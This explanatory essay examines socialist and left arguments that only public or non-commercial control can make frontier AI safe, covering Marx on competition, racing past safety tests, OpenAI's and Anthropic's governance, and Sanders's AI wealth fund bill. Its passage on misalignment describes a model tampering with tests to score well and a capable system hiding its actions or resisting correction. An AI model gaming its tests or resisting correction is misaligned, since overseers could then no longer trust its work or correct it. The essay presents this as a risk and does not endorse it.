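# Socialist and left arguments that only non-commercial control can make AI safe

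## What the claim says and what it assumes

Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build nearly all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Writers on the left have attacked these companies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, mostly over jobs, surveillance and the use of other people's work to train the models. Some go further and argue that no company can make AI safe while it works for profit. They say safety requires non-commercial control, meaning control by bodies that do not answer to private investors, such as states, public utilities, workers or commons.

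Small revolutionary groups make the claim most bluntly. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a Trotskyist publication, wants workers to expropriate the big technology corporations and run them as public utilities. In *Tech oligarchs, capitalism and the AI arms race*, published in the Australian magazine *Solidarity*, Dall writes that AI "won't be used for good under capitalism", though she does not think the technology is bad in itself. The Communist Party of Australia (Marxist-Leninist) raises the possibility that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could end humanity, and concludes that "the only solution remains socialist revolution." The Irish paper *Socialist Voice* sees "a choice between socialism and extinction", although the dangers it describes just before that line are unemployment, inequality and economic crisis.

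This claim is easy to confuse with the weaker one that public ownership would help. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders think it would. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they propose that the government take over the two companies if investors give up on them. Someone who thinks public ownership would help can also believe that good laws could make private AI safe enough.

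The word "only" means that non-commercial control is necessary for safety, not that it is enough. A state laboratory, whether reckless or careful, would therefore neither refute nor prove the claim. One workable arrangement under which private companies build AI safely would refute it.

Some "only" arguments are about who should own AI, not whether it is safe. Current Affairs' *The Only Ethical Model for AI is Socialism* argues that no individual can ethically own the models because billions of people wrote what they learn from. That argument would apply equally to a harmless AI. Dustin Guastella makes a similar authorship argument in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), alongside worries about jobs and a financial bubble.

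### The argument in four steps

Few of these writers set out their reasoning in full. Put together, it comes to this:

1. The main dangers of AI arise because companies build it for profit, in competition with one another.
2. Governments cannot make rules that hold against private owners.
3. Non-commercial control would remove the pressure to rush and cut corners.
4. Non-commercial control would not add dangers as great as those it removes.

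Schneier and Sanders support the first step with the history of the companies. The founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, feared what firms like Google and Meta would do with AI and promised to do better, but then gave in to the same market incentives. One objection is that some dangers come from the technology itself, so any developer would face them. Another is that states have their own reasons to hurry, above all military ones, and would do so even without pressure from shareholders. This second objection also counts against the third step, since a national laboratory with a foreign rival is still in a race.

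Reformers and socialists disagree about the second step. Dall expects governments to avoid strict limits because they want the profits that companies promise to whichever country leads. Others on the left fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it regulates. But Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) lists reforms that would leave the companies private: charging them for the energy they use and the environmental damage they do, taxing and redistributing their profits, enforcing antitrust law, and giving corporations a legal duty to people other than their majority shareholders. Quillette's *AI and the End of Capitalism* (2022), a reply to a Marxist argument, also prefers targeted regulation to revolution and cites European rights to data privacy and to explanations of automated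 decisions. An August 2026 post, *The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously*, complains that companies have made AI rapidly more dangerous without any legal consequences. Even if that is true, it shows only that rules have not held so far, whereas the claim requires that they cannot hold.

Critics of the third step say that changing the owner may not reduce the pressure. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the US government take half the shares of the big AI companies. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* replies that such a fund would do well whenever the companies did. If the chipmaker Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's stake in it would double, so its managers would promote chip sales as keenly as any private investor. The World Socialist Web Site, on the far left, similarly argues that a state with half the shares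 would have an overriding interest in propping up their price. Neither objection applies to a form of control in which nobody profits from growth.

On the fourth step, Quillette's writer considers a Marxist political monopoly worse than the faults it is supposed to cure. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counts public shareholding among the "extreme proposals". But the World Socialist Web Site again gives the harshest account of the state as an owner. It reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude, inside a targeting system made by Palantir, to generate more than 1,000 bombing targets on the first day of the war on Iran. It argues that workers should control AI instead of the existing state.

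The four steps support different parts of the claim. If profit causes the danger and no rule can restrain it, then private companies cannot make AI safe. This is enough to justify the word "only", but it doesn't show that anyone else can make AI safe. A reader who accepts this much but doubts that public bodies would be calmer or kinder than companies ought to conclude that nobody should build the most dangerous systems. Current Affairs comes close to this position. It suggests a moratorium for any "existential" risks, a category it calls highly controversial, and a government could impose a moratorium on private companies as well as public ones.

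### Four kinds of danger

People use "safe" for several different things, and the claim may be true of one and false of another.

The left writes most about harm to workers and users through layoffs, monitored and deskilled work, and addictive products. According to figures from the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, cited by the World Socialist Web Site, US employers announced nearly 400,000 job cuts in the first five months of 2026, and AI had become the reason they gave most often. The case for blaming ownership is direct here, because the wages an employer saves become profit. Even so, the claim that only non-commercial control can make AI safe looks too strong. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and, as Dall recounts, won a contract from studios that remained privately owned. Under it, AI cannot count as a writer and studios cannot force writers to use it. But such a contract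 protects workers with a strong union, and most workers in those nearly 400,000 jobs probably did not have one.

The claim could well hold for negligence, where a developer releases a system without testing or securing it properly. If a company skips a month of tests because a competitor is about to launch, removing the competitor and the investors also removes the reason for skipping them. Misuse is different, because it starts with a user who turns a system to crime or violence. Someone who wants a model's help in designing a virus wants it whoever owns the model. Public ownership could even make misuse worse. Schneier and Sanders hope that public models would be open, and if "open" means that anyone can download and alter a model, the owner can no longer refuse a dangerous request.

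Concentration of power is a separate danger because it can arise without an accident or a criminal. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick argues that AI working exactly as intended would gradually corrode liberal democracy by amplifying existing trends, especially the concentration of capital. Taking the companies from their owners would end that concentration more or less by definition. But if the new owner were a single government that also commanded the army and the police, power would still be concentrated, perhaps more than before. The claim could therefore hold for this danger if many separate bodies shared control, but not if one ministry had it.

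Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers and users did not intend. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its aims into it line by line. The system produces answers or actions, a scoring process rates them, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. But there may be more than one way to score well. A system rewarded for writing programs that pass a set of tests may learn to write good programs, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but the fear is that a very capable one would hide what it was doing or resist correction, because correction would interfere with what it had learned to pursue. A writer for the progressive news site Common Dreams says we do not know whether we could control a future superintelligence, and calls the assumption that it will always obey "an act of faith".

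Whether ownership matters here depends on why companies deploy misaligned systems. If they do so because they will not wait for better checks, an owner with no need to hurry could do better. If they do so because nobody yet knows how to reliably train a system to have the intended aims, a public laboratory using the same methods would get the same result, though perhaps later. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang's remark that most fears about AI are really fears about capitalism applies much better to layoffs than to this second case. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* mentions friends on the left who reply that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, and calls this reply "not exactly reassuring". Even if those friends are right, an AI that is also out of control would add to the danger.

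### Forms of control

"Public ownership" covers arrangements that have little in common. They differ in who makes decisions about a project, who gets the surplus (what is left after costs), and who can stop it. Who can stop it probably matters most for safety.

| Form | Who decides | Who gets the surplus | Who can stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalization: transfer of a company, or a controlling share of it, to the state | Ministers, or managers they appoint | The treasury, and any private shareholders who remain | The government |
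| Socialization: transfer of real decision-making power over production to workers or the public | Elected or representative bodies | Whoever those bodies choose | The same bodies |
| Public utility: a provider of an essential service, publicly owned or privately owned with regulated prices and duties | Managers, within limits that public authorities set | Customers through lower prices, the public owner, or private owners up to a limit | The public owner or the regulator |
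| Worker control: power of the people who do the work over what they build and how | Workers | Workers, as pay or shorter hours, where they also control the income | Workers, by refusing |
| Commons: a shared resource without a private owner | Contributors and users, under rules they make together | Contributors, as free access or payments | The community, while it still controls the computers and the copies |

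The distinction socialists argue about most is between nationalization and socialization. A state can own every share in a company and leave the engineers and the public with no more say than before. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that the technology was designed from the start to cheapen labour, so a new owner would not be enough.

Authorities set up utilities to keep water and electricity running, so a provider with a duty to supply is badly placed to stop for safety reasons. Schneier and Sanders avoid part of this problem by proposing to split AI companies in two. National laboratories under congressional oversight would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the computers. The laboratories and Congress would then be responsible for any decision not to build something.

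Most proposals combine several forms of non-commercial control. The World Socialist Web Site wants expropriation, utilities and worker control. Current Affairs treats AI as a commons, with votes on algorithms and perhaps small stipends for everyone, but leaves open whether existing governments, federations or guilds should administer it. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) doubts that a large government stake would deliver much in a country where the very rich have so much political power. It prefers many purpose trusts with different priorities, each holding a company for a stated purpose instead of for its owners' gain.

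### Who owns frontier AI in late 2026

None of these forms governs a frontier developer today. Google and Meta are conventional listed corporations. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. Anthropic followed in November with a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The leading Chinese developers are also mostly private companies, though the state directs them much more closely. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI laboratories, as Schneier and Sanders note, but these do not build frontier models.

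OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to classify, because both are public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines these as for-profit companies whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider other people only where doing so also serves the shareholders' financial interests. The ruling it describes frees a public benefit corporation's directors from the usual duty to get shareholders the best price when control of the company changes hands.

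So the form permits directors to put safety before profit but does little to make them do it. Under the statute they owe the public no duty, and a court will accept any informed and disinterested decision that some person of sound judgment would approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and in a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone injured by the company's AI can't sue on this ground, though they may have others.

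Both companies have added a further layer. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes Anthropic's, in which five trustees with no financial stake in the company elect three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 50.1% of those shareholders' votes. The trustees nominate the seventh director, who may break ties, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must agree to the nomination. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the company would have to remove directors, and might not be able to remove a majority.

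According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. When the company adopted this structure in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation can also halt the release of a model, as Not For Private Gain's *November update* points out. But at the outset, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. One of those who sat on both was due to leave the company's board within a year.

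On paper, a body that does not answer to investors already controls OpenAI. Anyone who still thinks OpenAI is a commercial danger has to argue that legal control is not the kind that matters, and there is some evidence for this. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a stock-market listing that year and gave safety work as a reason (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*), but the company kept seeking private money. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by December it wanted up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having lowered both figures because investors showed less interest than it had expected. An organization that needs sums like these has to care what investors think, regardless of its charter. The same would be true of a public laboratory that had to sell its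 services or borrow to pay for its computers.

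## The Marxist argument that competition makes companies neglect safety

Many writers who blame profit for the dangers of AI rely on an argument from Karl Marx's *Capital Volume One* (1867). Marx starts from two ways of using money. A peasant sells corn and buys clothes with the proceeds, which Marx writes as C–M–C (commodity–money–commodity). The process ends once the peasant has the clothes. A merchant starts with money instead. He buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110, which Marx writes as M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus the gain.

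The merchant starts and ends with money, so the trade makes sense only if the second sum is larger. If it was worth turning £100 into £110, it is worth trading the £110 for a still larger sum, and Marx concludes that the process has no limit. He calls money used in this way capital. Reinvesting the gain to make further gains is capital accumulation, which Marxists take to be the governing aim of a capitalist economy.

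In *Capital Volume II*, Marx lengthens the formula to M–C…P…C′–M′ because a manufacturer puts production between the purchase and the sale. An AI company follows the same circuit. It buys chips, electricity and the labour of engineers, uses them to train a model, and tries to sell access to the model for more than it spent. The model's safety affects this circuit only if it changes costs or sales.

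### Competition as an external force

Marx traces the capitalist's greed to competition rather than personal character. He writes of the capitalist's "boundless greed after riches", but later in the same volume he explains that this passion for wealth, which in a miser is a personal quirk, is in the capitalist the effect of a social mechanism in which he is "but one of the wheels". Competition compels him to keep enlarging his capital merely to preserve what he has.

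Marx's main example was the working day. Employers worked children for 12 hours or more, and he argued that free competition subjected them all to "external coercive laws", whatever the good or ill will of any one employer. His evidence includes a petition from 1863, in which 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, among them Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, said they deplored the hours that children worked but could not end them by agreement among themselves, and asked Parliament for a law. Marx also describes cotton manufacturers in Blackburn who agreed to shorten working time for a fixed period, which ended in November 1871. While output was low, the wealthier firms expanded at the expense of the small ones.

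The petition is probably better evidence than Marx's own claims, because the potters had no wish to help a revolutionary. But a sceptic could reply that large firms sometimes welcome a law because it hurts their small rivals more.

### The extra penny

Marx illustrates the mechanism with a day's work that produces 12 articles, each worth 12 pence (a shilling in old English money). He says each article "costs" 12 pence, but that includes the part of the labour that becomes profit. The employer pays out 11 pence per article, 6 for materials and tools and 5 for wages, and keeps 1.

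Then one firm finds a way to make 24 articles in the same day for the same daily wage. By Marx's reckoning, each is now worth 9 pence. The firm has twice as many to sell, so it cuts the price from 12 pence to 10 to find more buyers, and still makes an extra penny on each. The table shows the result in pence. The figures in the first two columns are Marx's, and those in the other two are calculated from them.

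| | Everyone uses the old method | One firm has the new method | A rival with the old method matches its price | Everyone uses the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles a day | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| Materials and tools, per article | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wages, per article | 5 | 2½ | 5 | 2½ |
| Price | 12 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Profit per article | 1 | 1½ | −1 | ½ |
| Profit a day | 12 | 36 | −12 | 12 |

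The innovator's daily profit triples to 36 pence, 24 of which come from the extra penny on each article. A rival that keeps the old method must either match the price and lose money or keep its own price and lose customers. All the rivals therefore adopt the new method, the price falls to 9 pence, and the extra penny disappears. Each firm then earns the 12 pence a day it started with. Employers as a class gain only if the article is something workers live on, because cheaper necessities allow lower wages.

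The example does not depend on Marx's belief that labour is the source of all value. An economist who rejects that theory would also expect the first firm to earn more for a while, the slower firm to do worse, and the price to fall.

### Testing as lost time

A better model can give a company the same kind of advantage as a better method. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company finishes a model its rivals will match in six months, and that having the best model brings in an extra $100 million a month. Releasing it at once earns the company an extra $600 million. Each month of testing before release costs $100 million of that, so six months of testing would cost all of it. A company with a two-month lead also loses $100 million by testing for a month, but that is half of its possible gain. After two months of testing, it is close to the position of the laggard in the table, which loses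 money by delaying instead of just gaining less.

The result is racing, which means developing AI faster and less carefully than a company would if it had no close rival. Everyone at the company may want to run the tests, but they also know that a rival may not run them.

This version assumes that testing earns the company nothing, which is often false. A bank that buys a coding model does not want it to leak customers' data, and will stop buying from a supplier with a reputation for leaks, so tests that catch this kind of fault can pay for themselves. The competition Marx described leads companies to cut precautions that mostly benefit people other than the buyer and the seller. In his day these were the workers, whose health he thought capitalists would ignore "unless under compulsion from society". With AI they might be the victims of a cyberattack who have never used the model that helped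 to plan it.

Marx thought capital was as little moved by the prospect of humanity's depopulation as by the chance of the earth falling into the sun. In every financial swindle, he wrote, people know that a crash must come and hope it will land on a neighbour. But extinction would kill shareholders along with their neighbours, so a company that was sure its model would cause it would have a selfish reason to stop. Marx's argument therefore applies to extinction only if the company thinks the risk is small or that its own restraint would make no difference. *Why We Fear AI* (Blix and Glimmer, 2025) quotes the usual expression of the second belief, "If we don't do it, someone else will." An executive who believes this can expect to face the risk either way, and so has a reason to continue for the profit.

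### Companies that lose money

Several frontier AI companies have lost huge sums, unlike Marx's innovator, who grows rich at once. Timcke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, cites reports that Elon Musk's xAI was losing $1 billion a month, and says that OpenAI and Anthropic covered their losses with repeated funding rounds. Google and Meta could pay for AI out of their advertising income. The others had no profits that a month of testing could reduce, so if competition made them hurry, the pressure must have come through investors.

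*Artificial intelligence, human flourishing* (Demarty, 2025), an essay in the British communist paper *Weekly Worker*, describes how that kind of pressure developed. After the crash of 2008, central banks cut interest rates almost to zero, and funds that had relied on safe government bonds looked for better returns. Some of their money went into venture capital funds, whose managers buy stakes in many risky young companies and expect a few successes to pay for the failures. Start-ups spent each round of funding on increasing their revenue, which justified a larger round. By the mid-2010s, early investors could profit by selling their stakes to later ones, even if the company never made a profit. Rising interest rates ended this in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Demarty thinks the excitement about AI came more from investors' need for somewhere new to invest than from the technology.

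Marx's theory can account for such companies. He called claims on profits that nobody has yet made "fictitious capital", and Timcke applies the term to OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion in 2025 when its annual revenue was about $12 billion. Marx also says in the first volume of *Capital* that speculation and credit open "a thousand sources of sudden enrichment". If a company of this kind is first, its valuation rises, which makes it cheaper to raise money for the next set of computers. A company that falls behind may be unable to raise enough to continue.

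New Left Review's *After AI* offers another reason why investors accept losses. It argues that AI companies keep prices artificially low until their customers cannot easily leave, and plan to charge more afterwards. If that works, the advantage, unlike the extra penny, will last after rivals catch up, so companies have even more reason to be first.

Still, the argument fits AI companies less closely than it fits the pottery trade. A factory owner with costs of 11 pence loses a penny on every article sold at 10, whatever anyone expects. Investors who will wait years for a profit could also wait three months for tests, if they thought caution would be profitable or feared lawsuits. Whether they punish delay depends on what they believe at the time, which nobody can deduce from Marx's formula M–C–M′.

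The argument also risks becoming unfalsifiable if its proponents treat a rushed launch as evidence of investor pressure and a delayed one as evidence that investors wanted a better product. A testable version would predict that companies cut safety work when a rival catches up or money runs short, and restore it when they have a comfortable lead.

### A will to profit that belongs to no one

Blix, a cognitive scientist, and Glimmer, a computer scientist who works in industry, take Marx's point about structure further. In Convergence Magazine's interview *Why We Fear AI w/ Hagen Blix*, Blix imagines a chief executive of ExxonMobil who decides to leave the oil in the ground. Investors expect lower profits, the share price plummets, the shareholders vote the executive out, and the successor drills. Blix says the same thing would happen even if all the shareholders were replaced too, so it looks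 as if the company itself wants the oil.

Blix and Glimmer describe this will to profit as "simultaneously somebody's and nobody's". The directors may feel it as their own wish, but they keep their positions only while they act on it. An oil well is a piece of technology that can extract oil, but because it is also capital, it must do so. Blix and Glimmer think the same of AI models, which are also expensive assets that have to earn a return.

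The ExxonMobil example assumes that shareholders can remove the chief executive. This would be hard at OpenAI and Anthropic because of their unusual voting arrangements, so the pressure to make a profit there must come mainly from the need to raise money. The theory would be wrong about a founder who already had enough money, because that founder would be fairly free to slow down.

Blix and Glimmer also reinterpret a well-known story about superintelligence, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole earth into them. They read it as a picture of capital, which also drives endless production for a purpose that does not serve the people involved. They suspect that people fear the intelligent tool when they should fear what owners do with tools for profit. This reading may well explain why the story grips people, but it does not show that such a machine is impossible.

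The theory also offers an explanation of why employers want AI. Marx thought competition constantly pushes capital to cheapen goods and, by doing so, "to cheapen the labourer himself". Blix develops this idea using Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), a study of how machines changed work. Blix uses "deskilling" to mean a fall in what employers must pay for a skill, even if the worker still has it. For example, employers once relied on skilled machinists to cut complicated metal parts precisely. When computer-controlled machines took over much of that knowledge, the machinists lost the bargaining power it had given them. Blix expects AI to do the same to people who work with text and images.

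In his example, a worker earns $30 an hour and takes an hour to make a part. A machine that halves the time cuts the labour cost of the part to $15. So does a machine that saves no time but lets the employer hire someone for $15 an hour. Both machines save the employer the same amount per part, but only the first produces more with the same labour.

The same reasoning applies to safety work. If one company finds a way to run a month-long test overnight and another drops the test, both save a month, and their accounts don't show the difference until something goes wrong.

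In *Inhuman Power* (2019), a book on Marxist theory and AI, Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff argue that AI on its present course is a weapon for capital that could make human beings obsolete, and that only a communist revolution can prevent this. Obsolescence would also affect safety, because workers whom companies no longer need cannot usefully strike, and companies would lose one of the few restraints they now face. How soon that could happen depends on how much work AI can take over, which Marx's theory cannot settle.

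### AI investment as a response to crisis

Competition may explain why an AI company hurries, but not why so much money went into AI. According to Timcke, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025. Timcke sees this as a response to overaccumulation, a condition in which owners have more capital than they can profitably reinvest.

This argument draws on Marx's theory that the rate of profit tends to fall. Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* gives the formula for this rate as s/(c+v), where s is the surplus that workers produce beyond their wages, c is spending on machinery and materials, and v is spending on wages. If a firm spends 80 on machinery and 20 on wages and makes a surplus of 20, its rate of profit is 20%. If it raises its spending on machinery to 180 and nothing else changes, the rate falls to 10%. Firms mechanize anyway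 because those that do so early earn extra profit, but together they drive the average rate down.

Unlike the extra-profit example, this theory requires labour to be the only source of surplus, which most economists reject. Timcke treats AI as an extreme case because the cost of training rose from about $5 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to reportedly about $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. The leading companies published no audited accounts at the time, and Timcke accepts that such figures fit the theory but don't prove it.

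Goodell Ugalde (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Economics*, draws on the American Marxists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy to reach a similar view. Baran and Sweezy argued that giant firms under monopoly capitalism compete less by cutting prices and more by creating demand. Goodell Ugalde argues that hospitals, universities and state agencies often adopt AI to look modern, without good evidence that it improves their work. *Beyond techno-feudalism* (2026), an article in the journal *Capital & Class*, also treats the boom as a product of capitalism dominated by monopoly and finance.

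If these writers are right, the pressure on safety comes from finance as well as from rival companies. Investors who badly need somewhere to put their money will favour companies that promise the fastest growth, and frequent launches keep that promise believable. Debt also sets a deadline for earning the money back. New Left Review reports that loans for data centres typically run for five to seven years, while the chips inside may be almost worthless after five. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that AI providers would need about $650 billion of revenue a year to earn a 10% return on their planned spending. Goodell Ugalde warns that a fall in AI shares would spread to pensions, jobs and public budgets, so governments may hesitate to slow the companies down.

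The crisis reading is more speculative than the argument about competition, and parts of it now look wrong. Timcke suggested that models might be approaching a technical ceiling, but they improved rapidly through 2026. By Timcke's own figures, Anthropic's annual revenue rose from $5 billion to $47 billion by the middle of that year, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of willing buyers. But investors' valuation of the company rose even faster, from $61.5 billion to about $965 billion.

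It is unclear whether a crash would make AI more dangerous. Companies short of money might cut safety tests first, or they might have to stop building larger models. The argument about competition does not depend on a crash, because companies can also neglect safety during a boom.

### What would have to change

If Marx is right about competition, better executives would not help much. Voluntary promises would not help much either, because a company that keeps its promise falls behind one that does not. Any effective restraint would have to bind all the competitors at once or remove their need to outcompete each other.

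Regulation is another option besides leaving capitalism as it is or replacing it with socialism. The Staffordshire potters wanted a law rather than a state takeover of the potteries, and Marx thought the Factory Acts' compulsory limits had real effects. To justify the word "only", socialists still have to show that no law could effectively restrain AI companies. Goodell Ugalde, whose diagnosis is thoroughly Marxist, recommends that governments make pension funds disclose and stress-test their exposure to AI, and steer investment towards energy, housing and publicly governed technology. Most of these measures are moderate enough for a cautious finance ministry to adopt.

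The figures in the table also don't depend on who owns the firm. A state enterprise or a workers' cooperative with costs of 11 pence would still lose a penny on each article it sold at 10. If OpenAI became a cooperative and its rivals stayed as they are, its members would have to choose between testing and keeping up, with their own wages at stake.

According to this argument, companies neglect safety because they must satisfy customers and investors while competing with close rivals. There are several ways to reduce this pressure. Merging all the companies into one private monopoly would remove the rivals, though its owners would still want to increase their capital. A publicly funded laboratory would not need to sell anything, though it could still have a foreign rival. Workers who ran a company could refuse a dangerous project if they could afford to lose the income. A society could also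 decide to build much less AI, which would mean fewer dangerous projects.

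## Public ownership through shares, national laboratories and utilities

Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist senator from Vermont, wants the American public to own half of every large AI company. In June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate. The public's shares would be held in a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned pool of investments. The bill still had no cosponsors in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. But Sanders has written the bill out in full, so we can check how much power over safety the shares would bring.

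In a New York Times essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders says the public should share in the profits of AI and have a say in how it develops. He mentions the fear that AI smarter than humans could act independently, "with potentially catastrophic consequences", and he has separately asked the companies to pause development. With half the shares and half the seats on each board, he argues, the government could use its votes to "block decisions that hurt our citizens". The columnist Harold Meyerson, also a democratic socialist, says regulation might not be enough because AI may change too fast for it.

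### Half of every share

The bill would transfer ownership through a tax that companies pay in new stock. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from a pro-market think tank, explains how this would work. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. An investor with 10 shares would keep them, but their stake in the company would fall from 10% to 5%. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever the company issued more shares, even as pay for its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number.

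The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and other equipment inside them, advanced robotics, or models that took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. It would cover chipmakers such as Nvidia as well as OpenAI. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz defend a tax in kind, which they had proposed before Sanders took up the idea. They point out that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. But the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders may challenge the law as unconstitutional.

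Many of these companies also do other things, so the bill would give them 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest. As Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, the AI company could not own, lend to or share directors with a business outside AI, and no such business could own it. The separation would confine the public's stake to AI, but it could make AI companies more dependent on investors. Google and Meta, for example, could no longer pay for AI out of their advertising income. Microsoft would presumably have to sell its stake in OpenAI.

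Raising money from investors would also become more expensive. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion, the fund owns half, and the company sells new shares for $20 billion. The company is now worth $220 billion, and the fund must still own half, or $110 billion. The new investors expect shares worth the $20 billion they paid, which leaves $90 billion for the earlier private investors, who had $100 billion before. Since raising the money would cost them $10 billion, many would probably prefer the company to borrow or to grow more slowly. Slower growth might help safety, but debt might not, because lenders expect repayment by a fixed date.

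### The commission's votes

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. Besides a chair and vice-chair, the commission would have one seat each for labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. Members could not own AI shares. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, though that protection may not survive recent Supreme Court rulings on presidential power.

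In his summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders promises that one member will have "AI safety expertise". The bill requires only experience in the "development, deployment, or governance" of AI. A former head of product at an AI company could therefore take the seat after two years away from the industry.

The commission would also choose directors for each company's board. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for doing so. This duty is stronger than the law on public benefit corporations, which only permits directors to put safety first. But the bill does not rank the five goals, so a director could cite public safety to hold back a model for three months or solvency to release it.

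With half of the votes, the fund could defeat any proposal that needs a majority, such as a merger, but could not pass one alone. On an evenly divided board, its directors could refuse to approve the budget for a larger model, but they could not order managers to stop training a model the board had already approved, because that order would also need a majority. Managers also make many safety decisions without asking the board, such as how long to test a model. So the fund would have a strong veto over new ventures but much less control over everyday practice, unless it won over at least one of the other directors. That might not be hard in some companies, such as Anthropic, where the founders' share of the ordinary shareholders' votes would fall from 50.1% to about 25%.

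If competition makes companies neglect safety, the fund's greatest advantage is that it would own half of each one. It could vote for the same testing period everywhere, so that no company lost ground by being careful. But the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in any way that coordinates "the competitive conduct of such companies", and a joint delay of new models would arguably do that. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when all the fund's directors have the same goals. It sees this as a fault because it fears collusion, but for safety, the loophole may be one of the best things about the bill.

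### The dividend

Each year the government could spend 5% of the fund's average market value on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. The press release *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, values the fund at $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans.

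The source of the cash is less clear. The fund could not be required to sell shares to make the payments, so Sanders expects to use dividends from the companies. He acknowledged to reporters that many AI companies are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. Companies pay dividends on all their shares, so they would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. Anthropic's total revenue was running at $47 billion a year in mid-2026. Profitable chipmakers might cover part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

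When a reporter asked what would happen if the companies remained unprofitable, Sanders answered, "We will see what happens." He added that Americans could not lose money on shares they had not bought (Munis, 2026, *Make AI work for ordinary people*). That is true of the shares, but if people came to count on $1,000 a year, the commission would be under pressure to find the money, most obviously by making the companies more profitable.

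### Support on the left and in the polls

In his Jacobin article *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence*, Dustin Guastella defends the Sanders plan partly because of the risk of a crash. AI stocks made up 45% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and financiers planned to invest about $700 billion in the industry in 2026. Guastella thinks a collapse would bring down the world economy, so the government will have to deal with the industry eventually. He argues that if taxpayers rescue the companies, they should own them afterwards, which would avoid repeating the mistakes of 2008.

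This is a good argument about who should own a company after a rescue, but it does not show that public ownership would make the company safer. It also only partly applies to Sanders's bill, which would take the shares before any crash and forbids using the fund to save failing companies.

Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) identifies three reasons in Sanders's essay for an AI wealth fund: to compensate the public for the writing and other work that trained the models, to steer companies' decisions, and to raise revenue. Only the second reason has much to do with safety. Another Jacobin article, *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026), argues that there is a strong case for taking more than half of the companies' shares. Other socialists oppose Sanders's plan because they regard AI as a weapon against workers, whoever owns it.

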